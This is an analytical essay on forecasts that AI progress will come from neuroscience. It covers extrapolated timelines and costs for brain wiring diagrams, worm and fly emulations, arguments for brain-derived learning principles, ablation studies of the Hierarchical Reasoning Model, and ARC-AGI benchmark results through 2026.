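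The wiring diagram of the adult female fly has 461 times as many neurons as the worm's, which was published 38 years earlier. That is 8.85 doublings, or one every 4.3 years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, nine doublings more than the fly, so at this rate its diagram would be finished in about 2063. The human brain is 19.2 doublings beyond the fly, which would put its diagram in about 2107.

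These dates are close to worthless, because a line always fits two points perfectly and so gives no estimate of the error. Someone extrapolating in 2023 from the worm and the fly larva would have found a doubling every 11 years and expected the adult fly's map in about 2085, but it came in 2024. The long gap after 1986 partly reflects how the worm's mappers worked. They traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs, and the project took 15 years.

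The choice of unit matters just as much. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has more than 10,000 times the volume, and the microscope has to cover all of it. Measured by volume, the step from the worm's whole body (0.002 cubic millimetres) to the fly's brain (0.04) was only 20-fold, or one doubling every 8.8 years. At that rate, the mouse brain, at 500 cubic millimetres, would be mapped in about 2144.

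Extrapolating from cost gives much earlier dates. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm diagram cost $16,500 in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. This means the cost halved every 5.3 years over 39 years. The *at a glance* summary uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. At the historical rate, the cost would reach the mouse figure in about 2040 and the human figure in about 2059. In the summary's own projection, the cost falls towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require it to halve about every nine months.

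Even the slower of these cost forecasts may be too optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are larger and harder to trace. Software does most of the tracing, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. For one type of mouse neuron, this takes about 40 hours and costs around $400 per cell. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing another $7–21 billion.

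Better tracing software would therefore do the most to speed up progress beyond the past trend. In 2025 Michał Januszewski and colleagues reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER let people check 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that held for the whole mouse brain, checking would cost $83–250 million, about as much as the imaging, instead of billions. The researchers measured the gain on high-quality images, so it may not carry over to every dataset. If it does, extrapolating from decades of human tracing is a poor way to predict when a diagram of the mouse brain will be finished.

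New ways of scanning and tracing neurons could also change the pace. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that once required an electron microscope. One team used this method to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, and a hundred microscopes would take less than four, not counting preparation. Another team gave neurons combinations of 18 proteins that act as barcodes, so that software can recognise two fragments of the same cell across a gap. This made the team's automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

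A wiring diagram of a human brain would still be hard to make. Imaging the brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes of the kind available in the early 2020s, and faster tracing would not reduce that number.

### The worm has a diagram but no working copy

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. The worm was an obvious candidate because its wiring had been known for 22 years. Volunteers and scientists started the OpenWorm project in 2011, and their simulated worm can perform basic crawling. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm also feeds what the simulated body senses back to the simulated brain, and its worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and no model yet reproduces everything a real worm does, such as learning which smells go with food.

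The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its input. Researchers have to measure those properties in living cells, which is difficult in such a small animal. BAAIWorm's developers checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and inferred settings for the rest from neurons with similar functions.

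Signals also travel outside the wiring. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons release small proteins that act on cells the neurons do not touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these proteins, and the simulations leave them out. The wiring also varies between worms. Two of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their connections, and the 1986 diagram combined several animals.

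More recordings would help, but it might take a great many. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict roughly the next 20 time steps, each about 0.7 seconds long. If errors kept shrinking with more data at the same rate, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the adult fly's wiring diagram to model more than 127,000 neurons, along with predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a connection, and 91 percent of the model's 164 experimental predictions were right. The model omits signalling outside the wiring, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. The tests mostly concerned the well-understood circuits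 for feeding and grooming, so the score does not show that the model is accurate for the rest of the brain. Still, the result suggests that the worm may be unusually hard to model because it relies so heavily on signals that a wiring diagram omits.

The *at a glance* summary now forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a project cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists expect simulating a human brain to take "a few decades". Neither forecast gives a probability, and the first could end in the same argument as Markram's. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, and Shiu's fly model already passes that test with about 91 percent. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a harder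 test, which is to train an animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

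## Forecasts that AI needs learning principles taken from the brain

A forecaster can doubt that anyone will copy a brain and still expect neuroscience to lead to general AI. On this view, researchers will discover how the brain learns and write those principles into software, without scanning anybody. This is a method claim, and the people who make it seldom attach a date or a probability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

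1. The brain is the only known case of general intelligence.
2. People learn from far less data, and with far less energy, than AI systems do.
3. Today's networks lack the mechanisms that make this possible.
4. General intelligence will therefore come from finding those mechanisms and building them in.

### Checking the premises

The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but one example can't show that there is only one way to get it. Animals were once the only known case of powered flight, and aeroplanes fly without flapping. Supporters reply that the Wright brothers learned something about steering from watching birds, and that it would be foolish to ignore the one working example of general intelligence. This is a good reason to study the brain, but it only weakly supports the prediction that AI will fail without learning principles taken from it.

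The premise that AI learns from far more data than people do is stronger. People see at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood, according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a profile of a company that wants to close the gap. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which is 5,000 times three billion.

The best objection is that children take in much more than text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as a large language model's training text. But children who are born blind also learn to talk, so visual input can't be essential for learning language.

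A second objection is that evolution trained the brain in advance. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador answered in 2019 that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, amount to 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections. Evolution can therefore only have supplied compact rules for growing and training a brain, and the forecasters hope to find those rules.

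AI also uses far more energy to learn than the brain does. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, put the difference at orders of magnitude over a lifetime of learning. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $700 at 20 cents each. Inefficiency stops developers only if they can't pay for it. They have paid so far, but they can't keep multiplying their training budgets by 3.5 every year for another decade. If they run out of money before reaching AGI, efficiency will matter much more.

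The premise about missing mechanisms has weakened most in 2026. In March, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in the games the AI solved.

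That expectation lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. People who think AI still lacks mechanisms found in the brain can answer that GPT-6 Astra had already trained on an enormous amount of text, whereas a child hasn't, and that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and clear endings. Both points are fair, but the model played these games efficiently without those mechanisms, so they weren't necessary here.

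Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Developers might reach general intelligence by other means before neuroscientists find the brain's learning mechanisms, or they might find equivalent mechanisms through mathematics or trial and error. Doubting current methods, as the majority in the AAAI survey did, doesn't imply believing that AI needs principles taken from the brain.

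### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known argument against building theories of the mind into AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that building human knowledge into a system helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then stalls and others overtake them with larger-scale search or learning. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

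Supporters of the neuroscience forecast reply that Sutton's criticism doesn't apply to it. He objected to hand-coding what people know and wanted researchers to build in only the methods by which a mind makes discoveries, which would include a learning rule taken from the brain.

This reply is right about the essay, but the essay still implies that brain-inspired methods must keep their advantage in practice as computing power grows. Most published comparisons use small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over an older network widened with scale, so a comparison of small models can overstate or understate a method's advantage.

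"The Bitter Lesson" is weaker as a forecast than its reputation suggests. Sutton chose a few famous cases after seeing how they turned out, the same flaw that Muehlhauser found in arguments about long-range forecasting. Sutton also didn't predict that larger language models would be enough. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end because they imitate people and don't learn from their own experience.

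### What the main proposals would build

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot handheld computer, has made the most specific proposal. The subtitle of his 2004 book *On Intelligence* predicts that a new understanding of the brain "will lead to the creation of truly intelligent machines". Hawkins thinks the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats one basic circuit about 150,000 times. In his later theory, each copy, called a cortical column, learns its own models of objects by combining sensory input with the sensor's location. When a fingertip touches a cup, a column would combine the feel of a curved edge with the fingertip's position on the cup. The columns then identify the object together through a process Hawkins calls voting.

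The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside his company Numenta in 2024, is building software on this principle. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested its first system, Monty, on 77 simulated household objects. Monty recognised the objects and their orientation after little training, and learned new ones without forgetting the old. This is the kind of learning the premises describe, but 21 years after the book, the system is still a very long way from general intelligence.

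Hawkins deserves some credit for arguing in 2004 that intelligence rests on constant prediction, since language models learn by predicting the next token. But their developers didn't need neuroscience for the idea, because Claude Shannon was already measuring how well people predict the next letter of a text by 1951.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind with a doctorate in neuroscience, and his colleagues made a more modest case in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and give researchers more reason to pursue existing ones, but that AI doesn't have to be biologically plausible. They expected neuroscience to help with learning from a few examples, transferring skills between tasks, and planning by imagining outcomes. Three years later, GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability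 that came from scaling up a language model. This doesn't refute the claim that neuroscience would help, but it shows that such a claim is hard to disprove.

In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and 26 colleagues, among them Hawkins and LeCun, proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as its living counterpart does. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. They argue that sensing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that abstract thought is a recent addition built on those abilities.

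AI proved theorems before it could match animals, as Moravec expected, so engineers don't have to work in that order. The embodied test is still a good one, because robots struggle with everyday physical jobs. If a neuroscience-based robot passed it first, that would be strong evidence for Zador and colleagues' view.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the neocortex and makes up most of the brain, starts with almost no knowledge of the world. A much smaller steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. Its signals, such as pain, hunger and the pleasure of company, determine the goals the learning system develops. Byrnes expects AGI to come from an algorithm closer to the brain's learning system, not from language models, and thinks it may need surprisingly little computing power.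 His forecast is easier to disprove than the others, because a language model that became an AGI would refute it.

### Companies betting on the premise

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco laboratory with no more than ten employees, announced $180 million in seed funding on 28 January 2026 to work on the gap in data efficiency. NeuronFeed's *flapping airplanes* puts its valuation at $1.5 billion. A summary of TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* calls the founders' philosophy "brain-inspired but not brain-constrained". One founder, Aidan Smith, who previously worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink, calls the brain "an existence proof that there are other algorithms out there" in remarks published by MEXC.

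That claim is weaker than the full argument and easier to defend, since it requires only that a better method exists. But the laboratory keeps its specific research directions secret, so outsiders can't judge its progress. Its funding shows that investors think the bet is worth making, but they can reasonably pay for a small chance of a huge return, so the valuation is weak evidence of how likely they think success is.

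Another company, Unconventional AI, is trying to design computers that approach the brain's energy efficiency. Naveen Rao founded it in 2025 and raised $475 million that year. Success would make AI cheaper to run, but it wouldn't show that AI needs to learn the way the brain does.

### Where past advances came from

One test of the forecast is how often neuroscience produced the important advances in AI. Convolution is the clearest success. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to find cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one place, and others that respond to it across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1980, and in 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision in the 2010s.

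Reward learning has a less direct link to the brain. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning partly from psychologists' studies of animal conditioning. In this method, a system learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward. The algorithm later helped neuroscientists explain the brain, when they showed in 1997 that dopamine cells seem to signal this gap.

Attention, the central operation of the transformer, owes even less to neuroscience. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it for translation in 2014 so that their network would not have to compress each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. The transformer's designers then removed recurrence, the feedback loops found throughout the brain, largely because networks without it train faster on parallel chips.

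These histories can't be turned into a reliable percentage, because researchers often notice a method's resemblance to the brain after developing it and cite the brain as the inspiration, and because it is hard to know what engineers would have found without studying the brain. In 2020 a team at Google showed that a transformer without convolution could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images if it had much more training data. This suggests that structure taken from the brain is most valuable when data is scarce, which fits the premise about data better than the conclusion that AI needs learning principles taken from the brain.

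### Training on a child's supply of words

The BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, also measure data efficiency directly. They limit contestants to 100 million words of training text, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 13, or to 10 million in a harder track. Much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children, and the organisers test the models on grammar and language understanding.

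Alex Warstadt and colleagues found that the winning design in the first contest outscored models trained on trillions of words. It was a modified version of BERT, a 2018 language model that learns by filling in missing words. Many other entrants imitated childhood by training their models on simple text first and harder text later. This mostly failed, although some entries improved slightly.

The second contest, in 2024, had a similar outcome. The winning entry was trained both to fill in missing words and to predict the next one. In the track for learning from images as well as text, no entry beat the organisers' baseline. Entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was fixed.

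These results weaken the claim that ordinary networks can't learn the basics of a language from as many words as a child hears. They don't show that the networks learn as efficiently as children, because the early winners went through the same text hundreds of times, while a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 contest limited entrants to ten passes through the text. The tests also cover little of what an adult learns from a few billion words, such as how to do a job.

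### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most direct test is to remove the brain-inspired part of a system and measure what changes. The best example concerns a model from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that this model, with only 27 million parameters (adjustable values), scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid.

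Wang and colleagues based the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on three features of the brain: a hierarchy of areas, different speeds in different areas, and feedback connections. HRM has a fast low-level module for details and a slow high-level module for planning. The low-level module updates several times while the high-level one stays fixed. The high-level module then updates once, using the result, and gives the low-level one a new starting point. In an outer loop around both modules, the model produces an answer, feeds its internal state back in and tries again, up to 16 times. A learned signal determines when it stops.

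HRM more than doubled the score of an ordinary transformer that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data. But they had added the stopping signal along with the hierarchy, so the comparison couldn't show which of the two changes helped.

Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's cortex, where activity in high-level areas spreads over 2.25 times as many dimensions as activity in low-level areas. In the trained HRM, the ratio between the modules was 2.98. They call this a close match, though it is a third higher. The modules showed no such difference before training, which suggests that the model learned it. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the hierarchy produced the score.

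ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports an outside analysis of the model. HRM scored 32 percent on puzzles that had never been public, a result ARC Prize found impressive for such a small model. It scored 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time.

| Change | Effect on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower |
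| Go round the outer loop twice instead of once | 13 points higher |
| Go round it eight times instead of once | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 loops, then use only one in the test | Over 15 points higher than training with one |
| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that are not in the test set | 31% instead of 41% |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Its contribution may be less than five points, because nobody had tuned the transformer and HRM used more computing power. Most of the gain came from the outer loop, especially during training.

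HRM was also less general than the headlines implied. It identifies each puzzle by a label and can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. Its training included the example grids of the test puzzles, though not their answers. The rules allow this, but it means HRM mostly learned to solve particular puzzles rather than a general method for solving them.

Wang and colleagues could answer that the outer loop is a kind of feedback, one of their three principles. That is a reasonable defence of feedback, but it gives little support to the claim that neuroscience was needed. ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles an existing design, the Universal Transformer. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than to its hierarchy.

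A simpler model that scored higher than HRM settled most of the argument. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the biological rationale and reinterpreted the two modules' states as a draft answer and a scratchpad. In its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network updates the scratchpad six times, then revises the answer, and repeats. TRM has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 40 and 5 percent for HRM as published. *Less is More* won the 2025 ARC Prize's first prize for papers, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

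Jolicoeur-Martineau also put some of HRM's features back into TRM and tested it on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for training | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The shortcut adjusts the network using only the last step of each module's calculation. Wang and colleagues defended it partly as something a brain could plausibly do, since neurons probably don't replay their whole history to learn. The shortcut also assumes that the calculation has settled by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that it usually hadn't. At least on Sudoku, one feature with a biological rationale seriously hurt performance. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, report that HRM can get a puzzle wrong when only one cell is left to fill in, and they trace this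 failure to the same assumption.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that TRM takes about as much computation to run as larger recursive models, because reusing the same parameters does little to reduce it. Recursion may not be essential, since Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small ordinary transformer that matched both models on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card.

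This evidence counts against one design and the explanation its developers gave for it, but it doesn't show whether Hawkins's columns or Byrnes's steering system would work.

### How large general models score now

General-purpose models have since scored far higher than these specialised ones. The ARC-AGI-2 scores below come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences aren't meaningful, but most of the differences are large.

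| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, tested by ARC Prize | 2025 | 2% |
| TRM | October 2025 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 37.6% |
| A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch | December 2026 | 35.7% |
| Yi-Chia Chen's contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |

The Astra score comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The contest scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). One of the top entries ran on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as TRM has. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), the entry's developer, Frieder, attributes its result to many complementary design and training choices, not to any single component.

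The 76-million-parameter model came close to the score that the best commercial model had reached a year earlier, without that model's huge training set. This result gives some support to the case for data efficiency in general, but there is no sign that neuroscience was responsible for it.

Every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize now reports two scores. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

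| Model | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns shows how much these models depend on what they can remember. Ordinary software for storing text and reasoning was enough to close the gap, though somebody who believes in brain-like memory might still count that dependence as evidence for it. ARC Prize doesn't regard a full score as proof of AGI. It is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas.

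### What would support the neuroscience forecast

The leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from neuroscience, but that doesn't refute a forecast about AGI, which doesn't exist yet. The forecast would be much easier to judge if it were stated like this: "There is a 30 percent chance that at the end of 2035 the top system on a named test will use a mechanism its developers took from a published neuroscience finding, and that removing the mechanism, with training data and compute held equal, will lower the score by at least ten points." Almost none of the proposals includes anything this specific.

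The removal test would be most convincing if it were run on models of several sizes. If the benefit shrinks as models grow, the mechanism probably substitutes for data or compute, as convolution seems to. A benefit that grows with scale would answer Sutton's objection and suggest that today's leading models lack something important.

A large jump in data efficiency would also support the premise that AI lacks mechanisms it needs, if it came from a mechanism found in the brain. An example would be a model trained on three billion tokens that matched one trained on 15 trillion across a wide range of work, when ordinary engineering could close only a small part of the gap in data efficiency. That would be far stronger evidence than another high score on puzzles.

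The forecasters could also fairly claim success if general models stopped improving at learning on the job or handling unfamiliar objects for several years, despite growing budgets, and a brain-based method then overcame the obstacle. A plateau alone would show only that current methods had reached their limits.

Similarities to the brain that are found only after a network is built should count for very little as evidence for these forecasts. If an ordinary network develops brain-like activity during training, its developers did not have to take that feature from the brain. Even if the first AGI is a language model, principles taken from neuroscience might still produce an AGI that costs much less to train.
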